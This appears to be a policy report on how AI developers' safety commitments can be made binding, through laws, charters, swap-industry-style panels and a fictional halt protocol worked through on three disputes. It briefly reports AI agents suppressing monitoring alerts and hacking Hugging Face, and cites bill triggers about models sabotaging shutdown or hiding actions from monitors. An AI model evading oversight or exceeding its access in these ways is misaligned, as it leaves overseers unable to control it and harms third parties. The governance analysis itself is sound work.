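| Means | Who can enforce it | Remedy | How the company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Consumer protection agencies, if the promise misled people | Court order, sometimes repayment | It announces a new policy |
| Corporate charter | Directors, and some shareholders | Dismissal of managers, or a court order | It amends the charter, if it has the votes |
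| Settlement with a state | The state's attorney general | Court order | It needs the state's consent, or uses an exit in the terms |
| Contract | The other party | Damages, or loss of a service | It lets the contract expire or finds another partner |
| Statute | A public authority | Fine or court order | It leaves the law's reach, or gets the law changed |

The White House accord of September 2026 belongs in the first row. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it might anger the administration, which is a serious risk for any developer after the Fable 5 shutdown. But officials might do nothing, or far more than the breach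 deserved.

Consumer law can give a promise some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated a broken privacy policy as a deception. A company's first case usually ends with an order to change its practices, and large fines come only if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an order from 2012. The FTC could treat a broken safety policy the same way, for example if a company told customers that outside experts test every model before release and then skipped the tests.

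Consumer law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge, because it covers false statements and the company announced the change. A business may generally lower its standards if it does so openly. Vague promises, such as a claim that safeguards are "sufficient", are also hard to prove false.

California is testing how far state law can constrain an AI developer. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits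 from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

The nuisance claim could matter more than the claim about promises, because it depends on the danger OpenAI created rather than on what the company had said. If it succeeds, a developer couldn't escape liability by promising less. But the suit could also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Silence carries a legal risk too, since CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

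### Charters and the California memorandum

A company's charter is harder to change than its policies because changing it requires votes. The charter of OpenAI's commercial company requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. Directors who approved a reckless launch to please investors would breach a legal duty. The non-profit that appoints them could remove them, and shareholders might be able to sue. People harmed by the model would generally have to sue on other grounds, because a charter governs relations inside the company. The charter settles who decides and what they may consider, but it sets no threshold or deadline, and a well-meaning board could still decide badly.

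OpenAI's charter is backed by a state's legal authority. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. When the company wanted to restructure its commercial arm in 2025, Bonta could have objected, but he agreed not to in return for a list of commitments. The memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025) recognises the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. It also requires the non-profit and the commercial company to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions. They must promptly send the contract, and any material amendment, to the attorney general.

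OpenAI's non-profit must also give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change in who controls the commercial company
- a change to the commercial company's mission
- a change to the charter that removes the non-profit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

An incomplete notice doesn't count, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the non-profit's expense. If the two sides disagree about the memorandum, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides. Neither side can end the agreement alone, so it is far more durable than a safety policy, which OpenAI's chief executive can change after hearing from his advisers.

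The memorandum still has several weak points. The attorney general receives notice of the four changes but cannot veto them, so he would have to persuade a court to stop one under his existing powers. The agreement contains no penalty. It protects the committee's power to halt a model but does not require the committee to use it. Much of the non-profit's control lasts only while it holds its special shares, and its board, which shares many directors with the commercial company's, may give them up. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' view that the deal had many gaps.

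Delaware's attorney general reached a parallel settlement and, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), will also receive advance notice of significant changes in how the company is governed. Both states could bargain because OpenAI needed something from them. An attorney general lacks that bargaining power over a developer that was never a charity, though a lawsuit can create it. If Bonta and OpenAI settle the case over Hugging Face, he could ask for terms the memorandum lacks, such as a fixed penalty or a duty to tell his office within a day of an executive overriding a halt.

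### How the swaps industry gave up deciding for itself

A contract can bind a company to a decision that nobody has made yet. The best-developed example is the credit default swap, which works much like insurance on a loan. The seller agrees to pay the buyer if a company, government or other third party suffers a "credit event" such as bankruptcy.

Before 2009, the buyer and the seller had to agree whether a credit event had happened. If they couldn't, they argued informally or went to court. A dispute over one swap could also affect the parties to another. Suppose a bank has sold a swap on an airline to a pension fund and has bought an identical swap from an insurer. The bank plans to use the insurer's money to pay the fund if the airline gets into trouble. But if the insurer denies that a credit event has happened, the bank may have to pay the fund and collect nothing.

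Since 2009, determinations committees have decided these questions for the whole market. ISDA (2012), the derivatives industry's trade association, describes their design. There are five regional committees, and each had ten seats for dealers, the large banks that trade the most swaps, and five for other firms, such as investment funds. It takes 80 percent of the votes, then 12 of 15, to decide whether a credit event has occurred. The ten dealers therefore needed at least two of the other firms to settle a question, and any four members could block a decision either way.

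If the committee can't reach 80 percent, three outside experts decide. Each side submits written arguments, which ISDA publishes, and then argues its case in person. The experts' ruling binds everyone in the market. The first such case concerned the cement company Cemex. The committee voted nine to six against finding a credit event, but the outside experts evidently sided with the six, because an auction to settle the swaps followed. Under simple majority rule, the buyers of the swaps would have received nothing.

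Hard cases are rare. By March 2012 the committees had considered more than 900 questions and decided about 96 percent of them unanimously. By April 2024 they had used outside review four times, and Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) discusses another panel in December 2025. The rules also keep committee members from profiting by dragging out the discussion, because every deadline for settling the contracts stops running once a firm has properly submitted a question.

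ISDA did this by publishing a protocol that any firm could sign, which avoided renegotiating each contract. Signing changed a firm's existing swaps with every other signatory. The first protocol, in March 2009, had 2,092 signatories, or about 2.2 million possible pairs. A second, that July, had 2,612. New swaps on standard terms refer to the committees from the start.

Before these protocols, firms could wait until after a credit event to choose whether to join a common settlement, when they already knew which method would pay them more. Now they commit in advance. Dealers can accept this because they buy some swaps and sell others and can't predict which rulings will help them. Regulators also pressed firms to sign, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York urged everyone to join before a deadline in April 2009. In addition, the industry wanted to move swaps to clearing houses, which stand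 between buyers and sellers and can't manage their risks if identical contracts receive different rulings.

### Judges with money on the result

Committee members often hold the swaps they are ruling on. A bank that has sold $500 million of protection on a company gains if the committee finds no credit event. Critics have long suspected that members vote for the outcome that benefits their own positions. Since 2016, the rules have required members to have written policies for managing such conflicts.

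ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review that the association commissioned, found these protections weak. The people who cast a firm's vote may know how much money the firm stands to gain or lose. A member can't recuse itself from a case over a conflict of interest. Regulators supervise the member firms, but the committees' secretary doesn't check whether a firm follows its own policy, and the rest of the market can't find out. The reviewers found a broad consensus that the committees generally reach the right result, although nine of the organisations they consulted were members. Most of the regulators they interviewed nevertheless named conflicts of interest as their main concern. One pointed out that the banks that manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies.

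Recruiting members has also become harder, since the work takes time and exposes firms to lawsuits and criticism. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three other voting members on the committee for the Americas from April 2026, though the rules allow for 15. If all 11 vote, a decision takes nine votes, so the dealers now need only one other member to vote with them.

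The reviewers suggested adding three independent members, such as retired judges, who could block a decision by voting together. That would work with the present 11 members, because 11 votes out of 14 is 79 percent, just short of the 80 percent needed to pass a decision. It would fail with one more ordinary member, because 12 out of 15 is exactly 80 percent, so a small change in membership can undo a safeguard that depends on a percentage.

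Reform has been slow. In July 2025 the committees created a separate body to change their rules, with representatives of 18 firms. O'Malia (2025), ISDA's chief executive, says this body may not take part in individual decisions and must consult the market for at least 30 days before it votes on a change. He also reports strong support for adding independent members and publishing the reasons for decisions. But market participants rejected a proposal for independent auditors to check members' compliance procedures, according to the law firm Ashurst. The voting members named in April 2026 were still all firms in the market.

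### What AI contracts could borrow

AI developers, cloud providers and insurers could sign a protocol of the same kind. Suppose it uses the threshold from the earlier example, a 20 percent success rate on a dangerous task. An outside tester reports that a model has crossed the threshold, and the developer disagrees. From that moment the model may run only in a restricted form, so the developer gains nothing by stalling. A panel has ten days to decide. If 80 percent of its members find that the model crossed the threshold, the cloud provider must suspend the public service within a day, and the insurer stops covering new harm from the model. If neither side reaches 80 percent, three outside experts have another ten days to decide.

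This would make the rule enforceable without any new law. The cloud provider wouldn't have to sue anyone, because it controls the computers. A single signature could also cover all of a developer's contracts with suppliers that have signed, so the developer could avoid the rule only by moving to a supplier that hadn't.

Some of the reasons the committees work don't apply to AI, though. A dealer both buys and sells swaps, so it cares more about consistent rulings than about any one result. An AI developer is always on the same side and would nearly always prefer a lenient ruling on its own model. Its rivals on the panel might want a lenient precedent, or might want to keep a competing product off the market. The protocol should therefore exclude the developer concerned and give its rivals at most a few of the votes. Insurers would be useful members because they lose money if they underestimate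 a danger. Cloud providers are not fully neutral. Amazon, for instance, rents computers to AI developers and is also one of Anthropic's largest investors.

An AI panel's questions would have to be narrow. The swaps committees compare public facts with written definitions, and they can't consider what would be best for the market. The 2024 reviewers wanted to keep that limit because looser standards would make rulings unpredictable. An AI panel could similarly decide whether a model crossed a threshold or whether testers used the right version, but it would be much less suited to deciding whether a release is wise. It would also need confidential evidence, such as a working attack, so its published reasons would have gaps that the swaps committees can usually avoid.

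A developer could leave the protocol by letting its contracts expire or by building its own data centres. Long contracts would help, as would a rule that the protocol continues to apply to any model trained while the developer was a member. Above all, developers would need a reason to join. Regulators and clearing houses put pressure on swap dealers. A large insurer or cloud provider could put similar pressure on developers by refusing to deal with those that hadn't signed, but it would lose business if its competitors didn't follow.

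### A law that enforces the company's own rules

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer write its own rules and makes them enforceable. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

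A million dollars is very little for these companies. A business with $20 billion a year in revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, or about four and a half hours' revenue, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The act doesn't define a single violation, so a court might count a 30-day breach as one violation or thirty. It also doesn't give the attorney general the power to halt a model. The damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine, since a court's finding that a developer broke its own safety rules would be hard to explain to customers and investors.

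The act makes it fairly easy for a company to escape its own rules. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait before the change takes effect. Suppose a model fails a test on 1 May, the company relaxes the relevant rule on 2 May and it releases the model on 3 May. It might have until 1 June to publish the new rule and explain the change. The attorney general could argue that the previously published version still applied on 3 May, but the act should settle the point. A better rule would delay any weakening of a framework by 90 days and keep the old version in force for models already in testing.

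Companies also have a reason to promise less, because the penalty applies only to promises they have made. A developer could keep an ambitious policy for the public and write a thinner one for regulators. Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's second document matters because, if the thinner document is the one that counts under SB 53, the company may face no penalty for breaking the fuller one.

Vague wording helps the company too. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a developer had broken the act. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model rated High for cyber risk, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Courts often interpret an unclear contract against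 the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on the press, his own suspicions and whistleblowers. The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, though most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

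In August 2026, a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, though it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may have been motivated by safety, competition or both, but a rule can be worth having even if its supporters profit from it. Congress could still override the act, which also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer.

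### Signing only if rivals sign

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge suggests a different kind of promise, one that takes effect only when enough competitors have made it too. A developer could then commit without fear of being the only one to stop.

Suppose there are five equal developers. A developer that accepts a strict halt rule loses $1 billion a year in business to each rival that hasn't. Each developer that accepts the rule also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $0.6 billion a year to every developer, including those that haven't accepted it. The table shows each developer's yearly gain or loss.

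| Developers that have signed | Each signatory | Each company outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –$3.4 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| 2 | –$1.8 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| 3 | –$0.2 billion | +$4.8 billion |
| 4 | +$1.4 billion | +$6.4 billion |
| 5 | +$3.0 billion | |

No company would sign first under an ordinary promise, because a lone signatory loses $3.4 billion. If the promise takes effect only after four signatures, no signatory can lose. But once four have signed, the fifth makes $6.4 billion by staying out and only $3 billion by joining (last column), so each company would prefer to be the one that stays out.

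Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation, because a company that refuses gets no agreement and no gain. But the requirement also lets any one company block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it has been pending since 1996. The alternative is to start with four companies and make it expensive to stay out. In this example, cloud providers, insurers and customers would have to impose costs of more than $3.4 billion a year on the fifth. The figures are invented, but any agreement that starts before everyone has joined faces the same problem.

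The agreement would also need a rule for handling cheating. OpenAI's clause lets the company decide for itself whether a rival has released something dangerous. A shared agreement could leave that decision to an outside panel and let the other developers relax only the safeguard that the rival's release had made pointless.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a joint safety body. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, suggested that the body could let competitors coordinate without any one of them having to slow down alone. It might set checkpoints that models must pass as they become more capable.

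Competition law limits how far developers could bind one another by agreement. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and three companies that promise each other not to release a model before March may have made one. A good motive isn't necessarily a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that justification.

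A shared safety test is easier to defend than a shared pause, because each company remains free to release any model that passes. The developers could also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge their plan, or ask Congress for an exemption. The swaps industry drafted its protocols in public, at its regulators' urging, which is much safer than having chief executives coordinate in private.

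### Companies beyond the agreement's reach

A developer can also try to escape the rules by moving. Leaving California wouldn't necessarily free it from the state's law, because it would still have customers there. Rules that depend on where a product is sold, like the EU's, would also still apply. Training is easier to relocate. A company could train a model in a country with no halt rule and use it only for its own research, where neither customers nor foreign regulators would see it.

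A developer may be able to soften a rule just by threatening to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an estimate that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, that money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but legislators deciding whether to raise the $1 million penalty will know what the state could lose. A federal law would make moving within the United States pointless, though a developer could still go abroad.

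Developers that publish their models' weights are the hardest to bind. A cloud provider could refuse to host weights that no panel has cleared, which would affect the many businesses that rent computers but wouldn't stop anyone with suitable machines of their own. SB 53's duty to publish a framework doesn't apply to a developer with revenue of $500 million or less, however capable its model is. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need further laws.

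Signatories will therefore sometimes face an open model that can do what they have agreed to block. Their agreement should specify the response in advance. If the open model helps users find software flaws, a signatory might lift its own restriction on finding flaws of that kind after an outside panel has confirmed that the open model has a comparable ability. This would give the signatory no reason to relax its safeguards against biological weapons.

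## A complete protocol applied to three disputes

By late November 2026, lawmakers had proposed several emergency powers over AI models, but none had become law. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would use such powers, what they would switch off and when that would be justified. A company and its suppliers could answer those questions for themselves in about a page.

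The protocol below is an illustration written for this report, and all its numbers are assumptions. Larkfield, a fictional developer, has a new model that is good at attacking software. A real protocol would list names and phone numbers beside the roles.

1. Trigger. Before release, an outside tester makes 260 attempts at separate tasks, half of them attacks on web browsers and half on industrial control software. It uses a version of the model trained not to refuse, and tasks that no public tool could complete when it drew up the list. If the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval for the success rate is 20 percent or more, the model stays off. An unfinished test can halt a model but can't clear it. After release, a credible report of a way around the safeguards starts the protocol.
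2. Decider inside. The head of safety has four hours to order a halt or restriction. Her deputy acts if she doesn't answer within 30 minutes or has a bonus that depends on the launch. After four hours the order takes effect automatically. The chief executive may object but may not lift it.
3. Decider outside. The insurer and the tester appoint a panel of five, with two alternates, each January. Nobody who works for Larkfield, a rival or the cloud provider may vote. An alternate fills an empty seat within a day. If neither can, the seat counts as a vote against lifting.
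4. Vote. Lifting a halt or restriction, or changing how the tester scored an attempt, takes four votes of five. Larkfield has three days to hand over the evidence, and the panel then has ten days to vote. If it doesn't, an unreleased model stays off and the insurer replaces the members who failed to vote. A restriction on a released model lapses.
5. Interim rule. An unreleased model stays off. A released model stays on but passes security requests to an older model. The same rule covers any model that Larkfield makes by modifying this one or by training mainly on its output.
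6. Emergency stop. Anyone who works on the model may impose the interim rule for one hour. A second stop needs new evidence.
7. Override. Two-thirds of the board's safety committee and a designated government official may together give named users the model for up to 48 hours. The committee's chair signs a record of the reason, the evidence, the expiry time and the head of safety's objection, and the panel gets it within an hour. A rival's launch isn't a valid reason.
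8. Rival's release. The panel may lift the restriction on one kind of attack if the tester shows that a rival's public model can already do it. The lower end of the rival's interval must be at least 20 percent. The restriction returns within a day if the rival withdraws or repairs its model.
9. Resuming. Either a retrained model passes the first test on new tasks, or the tester attacks the version meant for sale with every trick it knows and the upper end stays below 5 percent. The panel votes, and its chair signs a certificate that expires after six months or on further training.
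10. Binding. By contract, the cloud provider suspends the model within 24 hours of a notice from the panel's chair, and the insurer stops covering new harm. Larkfield also publishes the protocol in the framework that California's SB 53 obliges it to follow. Changes take 90 days and never apply to a model already in testing. Dismissing the head of safety requires the safety committee's consent.

### Twelve successes in 80 attempts

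Larkfield plans to launch on a Thursday at noon. On Monday the tester is less than a third of the way through.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 am | Tester | Reports 12 successes in 80 attempts, with an upper end of 24 percent |
| Monday, noon | Head of safety | Orders the halt with an hour to spare |
| Tuesday, 9 am | Chief executive | Objects that in four of the 12 successes the model recalled a published description of the flaw, and asks the panel to score them as failures |
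| Thursday, 9 am | Tester and Larkfield | Finish the test with 42 successes in 260 and hand over the evidence |
| Next Wednesday, noon | Panel | Votes three to two for rescoring, one vote short, so the model stays off |

On Monday the model could still pass the test if it succeeded in no more than 27 of the remaining 180 attempts. The chance of that was slightly better than even if its true success rate was 15 percent, and about 1 percent if the true rate was 22 percent. Running the remaining attempts was therefore a quick way for the safety staff and the chief executive to learn which of them was right, and the chief executive had a reason to pay for it.

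With 42 successes, the upper end is 21.1 percent, which is above the limit. With 38, it would be 19.4 percent, which is below it. The result therefore depends on whether remembering a flaw counts as a success, which the protocol doesn't specify. A working attack is equally useful to a criminal whether the model remembered the flaw or discovered it. But if the danger lies in finding flaws that nobody has described, the chief executive has a point. Larkfield could add a definition to the next version, but testers would eventually find another case that it didn't cover.

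If the head of safety hadn't responded, her deputy would have taken over at 9:30, and if neither had responded, the halt would have begun at 1 pm. The chief executive has a stake in the launch, so under the protocol he can argue but not vote. A panel member who opposes the release can't win by stalling, because she would lose her seat.

The interim rule also covers a smaller model trained on the halted one's answers, which the chief executive might try to release. The rule follows *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, under which a federal order would normally extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its output.

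Larkfield instead spends five weeks building filters that block dangerous security requests. The tester gets past them five times in 260 attempts, which puts the upper end of the estimated range for the bypass rate at 4.4 percent. The panel approves, and the model goes on sale.

### A bypass reported a week later

The next Friday, a researcher tells the government's AI testing office about a way around the filters. The head of safety is on a flight.

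| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:00 pm | Testing office | Phones Larkfield's duty engineer |
| 6:10 pm | Duty engineer | Uses the emergency stop, which sends security requests to the older model |
| 7:10 pm | Nobody | The stop expires and the bypass works again |
| 7:25 pm | Deputy head of safety | Answers his phone and restores the restriction |
| Sunday, 6 pm | Tester | Reports six successes in 260 attempts with the bypass, an upper end of 4.9 percent |
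| Tuesday, 6 pm | Panel | Votes four to one to lift the restriction |

The protocol failed for 15 minutes on Friday evening. The engineer's one-hour stop expired before she could reach anyone with the power to extend it, and she couldn't order a second stop because she had no new evidence. Each of those rules is sensible on its own. A third name on the list might have prevented the gap, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register three contacts with the government.

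If the deputy hadn't answered either, the restriction would have started automatically at 10 pm. If the tester failed to report, the restriction would continue past the three days Larkfield has to hand over evidence, because the panel's ten days don't start until the evidence is complete. Larkfield would therefore want a second laboratory under contract. If the researcher who found the bypass worked for the cloud provider, as Amazon's researchers did in the Fable 5 dispute, the provider would still have to carry out the panel's decision but would have no vote on it.

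The panel could not decide Tuesday's vote from the test result alone and had to use its judgement. One more success would have put the upper end at 5.5 percent, over the limit. The test also measured only what one laboratory could do with one bypass in two days, and a group that spent longer might get further. The dissenting member thought that likely. The other four could reasonably reply that the same is true of every model on sale, and ask the tester to try again in two weeks.

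An official might want the whole model shut off on Friday night, and Larkfield's contracts can't stop the government from using its legal powers. The powers lawmakers have proposed since the Fable 5 shutdown would apply to this bypass quite differently.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could limit his order to the period when the filters were inadequate, but six successes in 260 attempts might not amount to an imminent catastrophic risk. Larkfield could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

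The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The triggers listed in Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* mostly concern what a model does on its own, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage that no one intended. A person exploiting a bypass probably wouldn't trigger an order. An order could begin with a smaller step, such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. According to Thubron in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, a company would have 48 hours to appeal and would have to obey in the meantime.

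California's government proposed a similar interim rule in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a state order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Under such a rule, Larkfield's restriction would give officials a tested alternative to a shutdown from the first evening.

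### A rival ships first

During the five weeks in which Larkfield was building its filters, a rival released a model that seemed about as good at attacking software as Larkfield's. The release came at 10 am on a Wednesday, and by 4 pm Larkfield's chief executive had written to the panel. He argued that holding his model back no longer protected anybody and that he was losing customers every week he waited.

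He can't use the override, which excludes this reason. The rival's launch doesn't change the original test either, because the tester fixed its task list before the launch. His remaining option is the clause on rivals, so the tester buys access to the rival's model like any other customer and runs the 260 tasks. By Monday the model has succeeded in 40 of 130 attacks on browsers and two of 130 on industrial control software. The lower ends of the two intervals are 23.5 percent and 0.4 percent.

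So the models are only partly similar. The rival's customers can already attack browsers, but they get almost no help attacking a water utility's controls. One panel member turns out to advise the rival and steps aside, and an alternate takes her seat. On Thursday, eight days after the rival's launch, the panel votes four to one to lift the restriction on browser work. Larkfield still has to finish its filters for control software and pass the test for resuming before it can sell the model.

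The alternate cast the fourth vote in favor. If both alternates had been away, the empty seat would have counted against lifting, and the request would have failed with three votes in favor and two against. The rival could also have blocked the tester's account. Larkfield would then have had no evidence, and every restriction on its model would have stayed in place. This rule is harsh on Larkfield, but a looser one would let a company cite a competitor's advertising as proof of danger.

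The protocol uses the upper end of the interval to judge whether Larkfield's own model is dangerous and the lower end to judge whether the rival's already is, so doubt counts against release in both cases. Using the observed rate each time would be simpler, but a company could then cite a lucky run by a rival's model to justify release.

The panel still has to decide whether a second supplier adds danger. Competition between two companies selling the same ability may lower its price, and an attacker banned by one can go to the other. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't resolve this either. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's verifiers would judge whether a model's safeguards make its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A rival's launch reduces the extra risk from Larkfield's model, but it also reduces the extra benefit, since customers can already buy something similar.

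### Changing one clause

The table repeats the disputes with a single clause altered each time and the votes of the panel members unchanged.

| Change | Twelve in 80 | Bypass | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model stays off | Security requests restricted until Tuesday, apart from 15 minutes | Browser restriction lifted after eight days |
| Model runs without restriction until the panel votes | On sale for six days, then off | Bypass works for most of four days | Whole model on sale for eight days during the review |
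| Three votes lift a halt | Model cleared for release | No change | No change |
| Five votes lift a halt | No change | Restriction stays | Browser restriction stays |
| Emergency stop lasts four hours | No change | The 15-minute gap closes | No change |

The interim rule makes a difference in all three disputes, even though it doesn't change the panel's final decisions. If the model had been allowed to run during the first dispute, customers would have had it for six days before the panel reached the right answer. Larkfield's lawyers and its insurer should therefore negotiate this clause more carefully than any other. A developer might offer a stricter vote in exchange for running the model during a dispute, and the insurer should probably refuse.

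The voting rule matters only when the panel splits, and the votes in these disputes are assumed. Requiring five votes would let the lone dissenter in the bypass dispute keep a restriction that the other four members and the test result no longer supported. The calculations on panels of five showed that this rule also stops many safe models.

A four-hour emergency stop closes the gap because it can't run out before the restriction starts automatically, which also happens after four hours. Even a hundred mistaken stops a year would take up at most 4.6 percent of the time, and customers would lose only the newer model's help with security. Larkfield could choose a shorter stop if drills showed that someone always answers within, say, 90 minutes.

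### A checklist for real protocols

An outsider can look for the following failures without seeing any confidential test results.

- A trigger that has never been met. The company can't name a model or an incident that set it off. This may only mean that nothing dangerous has happened, so the better check is to apply the trigger to incidents that everyone agrees were serious. SB 53's reporting rule, which missed the break-in at Hugging Face, does badly on that check, and advocates want to lower its threshold, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act does no better. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where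 that attack began.
- A trigger that nobody can measure. Two people with the same test results reach opposite answers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post, makes this complaint about California's "emergency" and about the "serious and immediate danger" in the outline of another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act.
- A decider who can be dismissed by the person she overrules. The chief executive's signature is on her appointment or on the renewal of her contract. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, as thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reports, but a dismissal is a sign of this failure only if the person had the power to halt something. For outside evaluators, the sign is a contract that the developer can decline to renew. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay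 on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's advisers suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead.
- A stop that nobody has rehearsed. Staff can't give the date of the last drill, how long it took or which customers' systems broke. The same advisers want developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. A useful demonstration would take place on a Friday evening with the head of safety away.
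- A deadline with no consequence. The text says "within ten days" and nothing about the eleventh. Under the FRONTIER Act, one of the largest developers that failed to answer its verifier's report within 14 days would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. A default can work as well as a fine, provided it hurts whoever is late.
- An override with no expiry. The record has a start time but no end time, or it covers "customers" instead of named people. If the same exception appears every month with a new date, the company has changed the rule without admitting it.
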